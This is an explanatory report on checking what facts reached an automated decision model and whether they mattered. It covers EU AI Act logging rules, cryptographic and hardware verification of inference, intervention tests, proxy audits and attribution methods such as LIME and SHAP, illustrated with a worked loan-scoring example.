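Published checklists cover some of the records needed to check which facts reached a model. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) calls for operational logs, model versions, the history of each dataset, and the operator's rules for deleting data. A security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) calls for a record of who approved each security-critical action, along with the time, parameters and outcome. An operator could keep all these records and still not know that a scan had come out blank.

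The system has to write the log when it makes the decision, because much of the evidence disappears afterwards. Suppose the lender scores the applicant in January and installs software in March that can read scans. When she complains in June, the lender runs her file again, gets 45 and tells her in good faith that the model took her letter into account. That is true only of the June run, because the model never received the letter in January. Suppliers also retire old versions of their models, search programs re-index their documents, and nobody can recover a random seed that the system did not save.

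Complete logs create a privacy risk because they hold a great deal of personal data in one place. The operator can limit this risk by deleting the logs after a short time, but anyone who complains after that will have no logs to check.

### The AI Act's logging duty

European law will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These include many systems that make or support decisions about people, such as those for credit scoring.

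Article 12 requires the log to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. The article sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, but not for other uses such as credit scoring. Even for biometric identification, the log must include the input data only where the search led to a match, so it can omit a face that the system wrongly failed to recognise.

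A lender could therefore argue that recording the time, the model version and the score is enough. An applicant could reply that the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". She could also cite Recital 71, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which calls for records that make systems traceable and allow others to verify compliance (reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Her reading is more sensible, because nobody can trace a credit decision without knowing what went into it, but the article doesn't say so explicitly. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a log can meet the literal requirement and still not support a finding that somebody later needs to make, such as whether effective human oversight was possible.

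The rules on keeping logs have gaps as well. Providers must keep logs for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but only if the logs are under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same condition for organisations that use a system, so a lender that rents a model from a supplier may control, and have to keep, only part of the record. Six months is also short for a dispute, since CK was still in court years after the phone company turned her down. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists a duty on providers to give national authorities access to the logs on request, but not the person the system scored.

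None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law in 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, employment and similar uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some existing systems have a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Firms also lack most of the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

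### Checking a record without trusting the operator

A log is of little use to someone who suspects that the operator has rewritten it. Cryptographic commitments address this by locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint, after which the owner cannot change the data unnoticed (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string.

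Suppose the lender sends the applicant the fingerprint of her input record with the refusal in January. If a court orders the lender to produce the record in June, an expert can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one she received. Changing even one digit of the record would produce a different string. The lender should add a long random number to the record before hashing it. Her three yes-or-no inputs have only eight combinations, so without the random number, anyone who saw the fingerprint could try all eight and find hers. The lender can also build a Merkle tree by hashing fingerprints together in pairs until only one remains. Publishing that one string commits the lender to a whole day's decisions, and it can later prove what one applicant's record contained without exposing the others.

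A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but not that the model ran on it. Trusted hardware can help show this by running a program in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets an outsider confirm which program is running. Attestation doesn't identify the data that the program receives later, so the program has to sign a fingerprint of each input together with the output.

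Attestation adds little overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) ran language models in trusted hardware and lost 4–8% of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips and under 10% on ordinary processors, where they tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. However, everyone has to trust the chip maker. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, which is a problem if the suspected party owns the building where the machine stands.

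A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each decision, it expresses the whole computation as equations, from the committed weights and the input to the stated output, and proves to the verifier that it knows values that satisfy them all. "Zero-knowledge" means that the verifier learns nothing else, so a lender could prove what its model did while keeping the weights secret.

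Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums of products, and a method called sumcheck verifies such sums without redoing them. Xia and colleagues describe how it checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so about a million terms (2²⁰) take 20 rounds. In each round the prover sends a short polynomial that must be consistent with its previous answer, and the verifier replies with a random number. A prover who started with a false total can escape detection only if one of those numbers is among the few values at which the false and true polynomials agree. Solberg puts the chance of this at no more than *nd*/|F|, where *d* is the degree of the polynomials and |F| is the number of values the random number can take. With 20 rounds, degree 2 and about 2¹²⁴ possible values, the chance is less than one in 10³⁵.

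Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how much computing FlashProve adds. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove the responses of commercial services without changing how they run their models. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) presents proofs designed for audits that can take minutes, such as those of medical or legal decisions. The figures below come from different hardware and tasks, so they indicate rough scale but can't be used to rank the systems.

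| System | Largest model or part proved | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| NanoZK | one small block of a network | 94 seconds | Wang |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 70–95 times the normal computation | Solberg, Pogorelec |
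| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters (full proof) | 450 seconds | Song |

The proofs that take less computation have limitations. Sable requires the provider to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the table, that version's top-ranked token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights, so they suit auditors of models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the output.

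Whether a proof shows which facts the model received depends mainly on how it treats the input. Sable's proof covers the entire prompt, and the client must receive all of it, including any instructions the operator adds. If the operator secretly adds text before the prompt, the proof is for a different prompt and the client's check fails. In Wang's design, the auditor may see only a commitment to the input. The proof then shows that one particular input produced the output, but the auditor can't tell whether that input contained the letter until the provider opens the commitment.

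Weaker checks need much less computing power. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, and in tests it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But the checker needs a copy of the model, and the guarantee is statistical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values of a run but opens only some for checking. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model.

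None of these techniques would have caught the unread letter if the lender had applied them only to the model. The model did receive "default, default, no letter" and return 40, so the commitment, the attestation and the proof would all have passed. To catch the error, the lender would have to commit to the scanned letter when it arrived and apply the same check to the software that reads and codes it. This is easier with trusted hardware, which can run ordinary software, than with a proof, which needs every step written as equations. For a formula with three inputs, a court could simply give an expert the letter, the log and the formula.

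## Changing a fact and running the model again

A log can show that the model received the hardship letter, but not whether the letter affected the output. To test that, an investigator changes the letter's entry in the input, runs the same model again and compares the outputs. This intervention test requires only query access, the ability to run the model on chosen inputs without seeing its parameters. Lenders, regulators and court-appointed experts can often get it, but an applicant usually has to persuade one of them to run the test for her.

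### Setting up the test

The investigator first runs the original input unchanged. If a scoring model returns something other than the score on record, its version or settings have probably changed, and any further test would be of a different model. If the scores match, the investigator has five choices to make:

1. which fact to change, including every input that records it
2. what to put in its place
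3. what to hold fixed
4. what to compare, such as the score, the decision or the share of runs that end in refusal
5. how many times to run each version

The test's result can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a loan applicant earns $2,000 a month. Raising this to $2,100 may change nothing, while raising it to $6,000 may get her the loan, so a report that "income made no difference" means little unless it gives the figure the tester tried. Deleting her income isn't neutral either, because the lender's software may fill the gap with the median income, say $3,200, and the test would then compare $2,000 with $3,200.

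Changing one fact while holding everything else fixed can also give the model contradictory inputs. For example, if the model receives both her income and her debt-to-income ratio, and the tester changes only the income, the ratio no longer matches it. The tester can recalculate the ratio, but any change in the output then reflects both inputs.

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) presents a general method, called QII, for measuring how much an input influences a model's results. The standard test replaces the input with values drawn at random from the population. The input's influence on one person's result is the share of draws that change that result. A tester can instead substitute the values of one particular person, which is useful when an applicant asks why a lender refused her but approved her neighbour.

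In one example, a removals company uses a model to hire staff. Lifting ability is strongly correlated with gender, and the model approves 20% of the women who apply. An analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, and the number of women approved stays the same. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, the hiring of women rises by 20%. The model therefore relies on lifting ability and not on the gender field. Nobody could have learned this from the correlation between gender and hiring.

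### Redundant facts and joint tests

For the applicant with two default records and a hardship letter, the loan formula gives these results:

| Change to the input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | Refused |
| Remove the bureau's default record | 45 | Refused |
| Remove the bank's default record | 45 | Refused |
| Remove both default records | 75 | Approved |
| Remove the letter | 40 | Refused |

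The two default records are redundant, so testing one input at a time misses their effect on the model's output. Only changing both records at once reveals it.

Changing a single input often has no effect on a model's result with real data, too. Datta and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on 19,537 people. For more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the result. Changing several inputs together was more likely to affect it.

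Testing every combination of inputs is impractical, since a model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs, 9,880 sets of three, and more than a trillion combinations in all. It helps to start from the fact in dispute rather than the list of inputs. If the question is whether the applicant's defaults counted against her, the tester should find every input that records a default and change them all together. This takes some knowledge of the data, since a default may also show up in a field such as "months since last missed payment".

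A joint test shows what the defaults cost the applicant, but not how to divide the cost between the two records. The bureau's record is worth nothing if the tester removes it first, and 30 points if the tester has already removed the bank's. (Shapley values, a way of averaging over such orders, come up in the next section.)

The letter affects the score but changes no applicant's decision, so a tester who could see only decisions would miss its effect. An unchanged decision is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored a fact, and a tester should ask for the scores.

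### Models that give different answers each time

The loan formula always returns the same score for the same input, so one run of each version is enough. A language model's output usually varies between runs, so each version needs many runs. Suppose a lender uses a language model to recommend approving or refusing each application, and one refused application mentions a six-month gap in employment. The investigator runs the application 200 times as written and 200 times with the gap filled. The model recommends refusal in 120 runs with the gap (60%) and 100 without it (50%).

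The difference is 10 percentage points, but some of it may be luck. For independent runs, the usual estimate of the uncertainty is

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.0495

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.7 points and a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 19.7 points. The gap probably raised the chance of refusal, but the effect could be tiny or twice the measured difference. With only 50 runs of each version and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −9 to 29 points, and the investigator could not rule out that the gap had no effect. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

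This calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the system reuses the same random seed, 200 runs may amount to one run copied 200 times. It also assumes the investigator chose the fact in advance. Someone who tests 20 facts that have no effect has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result if the tests are independent. A report should therefore list every fact the investigator tried.

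The applicant received only one refusal and will want to know whether the gap caused it. Even exact refusal rates, 60% with the gap and 50% without it, only give a range for the chance that it did. Suppose 100 runs with the gap produce 60 refusals, and repeating them without the gap, using the same random numbers, produces 50. At most 50 of the original 60 refusals can recur, so at least 10 depended on the gap. As many as 50 may have depended on it, because the runs without the gap include 50 approvals. The chance that the gap caused her refusal is therefore between one in six and five in six.

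Holding the random numbers fixed can narrow this down. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) treats the source of randomness as another input, which the tester keeps the same in both runs. This can reveal an influence that doesn't show up in refusal rates. Suppose a program tosses a coin and approves applicants with a letter on heads and applicants without one on tails. Both groups are approved half the time, but for any given toss the letter decides the outcome. With a language model, the tester would need the saved seed and a system that reproduces its own output, and many systems don't.

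### Combinations that don't occur in real life

Changing one fact and holding the rest fixed can describe a person who could hardly exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model will still return a score, but its training data contained few or no examples of such people.

*Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) examines this problem with a credit model that uses age and income, in a population where young people earn little and older people earn more. Three models can make almost the same predictions for everybody in this population and still respond differently when a tester varies income and holds age fixed. Ordinary data cannot reveal these differences, which is a strong reason to run the test. But the test relies on young high earners and old low earners, who are rare in the data. Training that controls a model's behaviour on typical people leaves it unconstrained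 on people far outside that range. A lender could therefore check its model carefully on real applicants and still get a strange result from an intervention test.

The model does produce the strange result for that input, but whether this matters depends on the dispute. An applicant who really is 24 and well paid has good reason to care. For others, the tester can take replacement values from actual applicants who resemble them. This usually means changing several inputs together, which makes the comparison more realistic but makes it harder to tell which input was responsible.

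### Influence through other inputs

Changing one input and running the model again measures that input's direct influence, so it can miss a fact that acts through a proxy. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which a housing lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses zip codes, which are closely linked to race in a segregated city. Changing the applicant's recorded race would then have no effect. Removing both race and zip code would show their combined effect, but it would also remove any other information the zip code carries about the loan.

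The solution is to edit the other inputs just enough that nobody could work out the removed fact from them. Suppose two groups of applicants have different incomes. The person 30% of the way up the first group earns $2,000 a month, and the person 30% of the way up the second earns $3,000. The method gives both of them $2,500, and does the same at every other position. People keep their income rank within their group, but nobody can tell which group a person belongs to from their income. The tester edits every other input in this way, runs the model on the edited data and takes the loss in accuracy as the indirect influence of group membership.

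Adler and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which input B was always twice input A, and input C was A with its sign reversed. They trained a simple decision tree that used only A. An earlier method, which tests direct influence, correctly showed that disturbing B or C did not change the tree's answers. With the new method, removing A, B or C cut accuracy to between 50% and 53%, about the level of guessing, because each carries the same information.

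The new method therefore rates B as highly influential even though the tree never reads it. This is the right result for someone worried about race affecting decisions through zip codes, but it would mislead someone checking whether a lender's model read a particular document, because the model may have got the same information elsewhere.

By contrast, QII assigns no influence to an input the model doesn't receive. Datta and colleagues trained models with and without gender as an input. In one pair, leaving gender out hardly changed the correlation between gender and the model's predictions (0.218 against 0.215), but gender's measured influence fell from 0.036 to exactly zero. QII can find proxies for gender by testing which inputs cause the model's predictions to differ between men and women. Adler and colleagues object that this scores each proxy separately and so misses the influence the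 proxies share.

The Adler method edits one input at a time, so it may not remove information that only a combination of inputs reveals. It gives an average for a population, so it cannot show whether race affected the result for one applicant. *Auditing Black Box Models*, a set of slides by the same group, notes that the method tests one fixed model. A lender that retrains its model needs a new test, because the new model may rely on different proxies.

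Later methods try to separate direct from indirect influence. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) uses a diagram of which facts cause which others. In the loan example, the diagram might show that illness leads to hardship letters, which lead to higher scores. A measure of influence based on the diagram can include this indirect effect, but someone has to draw the diagram correctly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents an auditing tool called Condor, which checks whether a protected fact is linked to a model's rankings, and then whether any link remains after allowing for legitimate inputs. On census data, Condor detected a direct influence of race on the ranking.

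Some recent methods are simpler. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) runs each job application twice, once unchanged and once with a list of proxies neutralised, and flags the application if the outcome changes. Every flag comes with a concrete example of the change, which is useful in a dispute. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence, because the test cannot detect a proxy missing from its list.

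One way to draw up the list is to look for values that give a person's group away. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works for the online lender Upstart, flags an input if any range of its values contains an unusually high share of one group. He sets the threshold as

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is how many times more common the value must be among members than among others. If B is 19, an input fails for a group that makes up half of applicants when 95% of the people with some value belong to the group. For a group that makes up 3%, the threshold falls to 37%. A fixed threshold of 95% would demand far stronger evidence for the smaller group, with B at about 614. The test examines one input at a time, so it too misses combinations. It also shows only what an input could reveal, and the investigator still has to run the model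 to see whether it makes use of that.

### Hospital markers in medical images

Possible proxies are hardest to list for images, because the model receives a grid of pixels and nobody knows in advance what they reveal. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two sources. Markers such as the label for the patient's left or right side helped to identify the hospital.

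Ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with a score of 0.861, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from the third system, in Indiana.

That drop could have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied how the cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from those two hospitals. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model did better at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that networks learn to use the hospital as a shortcut when it helps predict pneumonia in the training data, but it does not show whether the hospital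 affected any one patient's diagnosis.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) tested ten models for analysing tissue samples, and the medical centre could be recovered with 93–99% accuracy from all but one. That shows only that the models encoded the centre. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the centre influenced diagnoses. The researchers used six such models to train classifiers on data in which the centre and the diagnosis were increasingly correlated, and always tested them on data where the two were unrelated. Accuracy generally fell as the correlation in training rose, so the classifiers were relying on the centre. A standard statistical correction for differences between centres made results worse in 34 of 48 comparisons.

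A model can also infer a diagnosis from signs of its treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier model that scored 0.940 for collapsed lungs on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own test of a newer model, MedCLIP, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812). But the drain labels were poor. When they looked closely at five images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Comparing patients with and without drains is also weaker than an intervention test, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

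A true intervention test would add or remove a drain in one patient's X-ray and change nothing else. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *RoentMod*, using software that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. They added one condition at a time to X-rays with no reported disease and ran four diagnostic models on the results. Adding one condition also changed the models' predictions for the others, which the researchers interpret as the use of shortcuts.

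The edits were too imprecise to settle the question. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but no genuine images were mixed in to check their judgement. The software also added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of images for most conditions and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in one of these images may be correct. Investigators who use this kind of software therefore have to check what else changed in the image before blaming the model.

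### A blinded audit of 32 stroke models

In most of these studies, nobody knew for certain what the model relied on, so it was hard to say how often the tests were right. Liu and Yang (2026) addressed this problem in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* by planting faults themselves. They tested whether a language model with only query access to a medical model could find the faults and describe what the medical model does.

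They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. From the 25 facts recorded about each patient on entry, they trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression, two kinds based on decision trees, and a neural network. Each kind predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three faulty copies of each, with one fault per copy:

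- a group of patients whose risk the model understated, such as people aged 80 or over with a particular type of stroke
- a risk factor with its effect reversed, so that being drowsy on arrival lowered the predicted risk, for example
- a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159

The faults were mostly large. The understated groups and the sudden steps shifted the prediction by 1.0 in log-odds, enough to change a 50% risk to about 27% or 73%.

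OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. It could write code to send made-up patients to the model and get predictions back, but could not see the model's parameters or any patient records. It was instructed to describe the model and list any problems of the three kinds, but was not told that anyone had planted them. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first session, and a program applied them. They logged every call the auditor made and found no attempt in these sessions to look inside the models.

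GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 sessions, or 96%. Its three sessions on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 faults, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It missed the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 faults.

The script had an advantage because its writers knew exactly which kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra also searched for the three known kinds of fault, but it had to use its own medical knowledge and choose how to search. Someone who wants to know whether a model used a particular fact already knows what to look for, as the script's writers did, so a few lines of code that change the fact and rerun the model may serve them better than an open-ended audit.

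GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems in the audits, 1,132 in all. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 655 of those (60%) failed, where Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. The program checked each report against the model's average behaviour. A report that a group's risk was wrong passed only if the risk was off by at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a report of a step passed only if the step was at least that large. A report that a risk factor worked backwards passed only if the factor's average effect was reversed.

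Liu and Yang looked more closely at the failures afterwards and sorted them into three groups:

| What the model actually did | Reports | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the reported effect on average, but below the 0.25 threshold | 412 | 63% |
| Showed it for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 12% |
| Did not show it in either of these checks | 164 | 25% |

Nearly all of the first group were small steps in the tree-based models, whose predictions move in steps. Their median size was 0.15, and about one in eight was below 0.05. So most of the failed reports described something real, though often too small to matter. The last group makes up 15% of all the reports the program could check. Some of these may hold only for the patient profile GPT-6 Astra had constructed. This sorting deserves less weight than the main result because Liu and Yang chose its categories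 after seeing the data.

In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, the planted fault came first on the list, so the ranking would help an investigator who knew that the model had a serious fault. But GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models. The first problem passed the check in only six of these, and in 11 the program could not find it. An investigator therefore can't conclude that something is wrong with a model just because GPT-6 Astra confidently lists a problem first.

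GPT-6 Astra was better at describing the models. For each one, it wrote a simpler formula to imitate the model's predictions. These formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the predictions on average, compared with 95.9% for a formula fitted by a conventional method, but they were hard to read because they typically had 128 terms. An accurate description of a model may also be wrong about patients. Of 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the clean models, only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts.

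Seeing the weights made little difference. Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks, this time also letting GPT-6 Astra read the networks' weights, which are their internal numbers. Its formulas then accounted for 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% through queries alone. The comparison covered only six sessions, and neither network had a planted fault.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a companion study of simulated networks, tested the same question more thoroughly by hiding known relationships in networks of up to 38,401 weights. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it recovered the hidden relationship every time, with or without the weights. In all three sessions with weight access and all three without, it also found a group of patients whose risk one network understated. When it had to read the weights without running code, it became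 unreliable at around 3,500 weights.

They also cite a study in which query access did worse than reading the weights, but the auditor in that study had few queries and no tools. Query access may therefore be enough for an investigator to test what a firm's model responds to without seeing its secret weights, provided that the firm allows plenty of queries and lets the investigator choose the inputs. However, these networks were small and took tables of numbers as inputs, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

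An auditor's reports can be wrong, so each one needs its own test. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automates this testing. It breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, edits the input to test each one, and runs the model again. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and drops or qualifies those it cannot settle. The researchers tried it on models trained to play a survival game and measured how often an explanation correctly predicted what the model would do in a new situation. The system scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing method, so more than half of its predictions were still wrong.

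The system rejects the claim that a fact was critical if the model makes the same choice without it. If it tested the loan applicant's two default records only separately, it would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, because one record would remain in each test.

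## Reading scores that divide a decision among its inputs

Testing one default record at a time misses the combined effect of the two records, and testing every combination of inputs takes too many runs. Feature attribution methods offer a shortcut by giving each input a single number, its share of the output. Lenders can use these numbers to choose which reasons to give for refusing a loan, and image software can use them to highlight parts of a scan. An investigator may well receive a list of attributions before getting access to the model.

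These scores depend on both the model and what the method compares the input with. For most methods, that comparison point is a *baseline*, a reference input or population that stands for the absence of the facts in question. An attribution of −15 for a default record means little until the reader knows the baseline.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a model's behaviour near one input with a formula simple enough to read. It needs only query access and works in five steps:

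1. Describe the input as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as words in a letter, patches of an image or entries in a loan file.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs. Each part's coefficient is its attribution.

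The fit makes the following total as small as possible, where f(z) is the model's output for copy z and g(z) is the simple formula's:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

D(z) is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as that distance grows. The original input takes the place of the baseline used in other methods, but the user still has to choose σ and decide what replaces a removed part.

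The loan formula (70 points, minus 30 for any default, plus 5 for a letter) has only eight possible inputs, so an analyst can run them all. If all eight inputs get equal weight, the best linear fit is 62.5 points, minus 15 for each default record, plus 5 for the letter. This fit gives the applicant 37.5 points, but the model gives her 45.

If each removed entry instead divides a copy's weight by four, the coefficient for each default record shrinks from −15 to −6, and the fitted score is 43.8. As the analyst narrows the neighbourhood further, the coefficients approach zero, which matches the result of removing one record at a time. The lender's model is the same throughout, and LIME has no rule for choosing the right width.

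With longer files the analyst has to sample the copies, which makes the result partly random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that removing patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the picture. They also acknowledge that no weighted sum will match a model whose response is strongly curved even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits the model on the altered copies, and an investigator who receives a LIME explanation should ask for that figure.

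LIME can still reveal things that nobody thought to test. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. For one post, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. A count of the training data supported the attribution, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

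### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the widely used SHAP method on them. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score as the earnings.

The analyst starts with the baseline file, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and notes how far the score moves at each switch. The movement can depend on the order, so the analyst averages over all possible orders. For the loan applicant, take as the baseline a file with no defaults and no letter, which scores 70:

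| Order of switching | Bureau default | Bank default | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau, bank, letter | −30 | 0 | +5 |
| Bureau, letter, bank | −30 | 0 | +5 |
| Bank, bureau, letter | 0 | −30 | +5 |
| Bank, letter, bureau | 0 | −30 | +5 |
| Letter, bureau, bank | −30 | 0 | +5 |
| Letter, bank, bureau | 0 | −30 | +5 |
| **Average** | **−15** | **−15** | **+5** |

The three averages sum to −25, which is exactly 45 − 70. With *n* inputs, the general formula for input *i* is

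φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

The single-record test found no effect for either default record, while the Shapley values give each of them −15. Both results are correct, because the Shapley values split the 30 points she lost because of the two records together. The Shapley values better reveal that her defaults mattered, but no correction she could make would gain her 15 points.

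A different baseline changes the attributions even though the applicant and the formula stay the same:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Bureau default | Bank default | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defaults, no letter | 70 | −15 | −15 | +5 |
| No defaults, letter | 75 | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Default in the bank's file only, no letter | 40 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Average over all applicants | 64.5 | −12 | −12 | +4.5 |

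The last row assumes that 20% of applicants have a default in both records, the rest have none, and 10% have sent a letter. Every row adds up to 45 minus the baseline score. A lender that chose the third baseline could therefore present a complete and correctly calculated account in which the defaults did not lower the applicant's score.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties. The attributions add up to the output, absent inputs get zero, and changing the model so that an input contributes more never lowers that input's attribution. LIME can fail the first property, as the fitted score of 37.5 shows. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make a LIME-style fit return Shapley values. The weights on the applicant's own file and on the baseline are infinite, which forces the formula to match the model at both.

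People sometimes cite this proof as a reason to trust SHAP over other methods. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that there are many ways to apply Shapley's formula to a model and that they give very different results. The main choice is how to fill in the inputs that the analyst has not yet switched:

- from one reference file, as in the first three rows of the table (baseline Shapley, the version Sundararajan and Najmi propose)
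- from the population at random, as in the last row (marginal)
- from people who match the applicant on the inputs already switched (conditional)

The conditional version can give credit to an input that the model never reads. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows this with a weighted sum in which one input has a weight of zero but is correlated with an input the model uses. The two receive equally high conditional values. If low earners default more often, the same method could assign part of a refusal to low income even though the loan formula has no income field. This may help someone looking for proxies, but it isn't evidence that the model received the applicant's income. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and gives the marginal version, so a report labeled "SHAP" could contain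 either.

The attributions also depend on which output the analyst explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the signs of the attributions and the top-ranked input can depend on whether the output is a probability, its log-odds or a yes-or-no decision. If the analyst counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0, each of the applicant's default records gets −0.5 and her letter gets 0. The letter changed the score but never the decision, so its attributions of 5 for the score and 0 for the decision are both right.

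### Integrated Gradients

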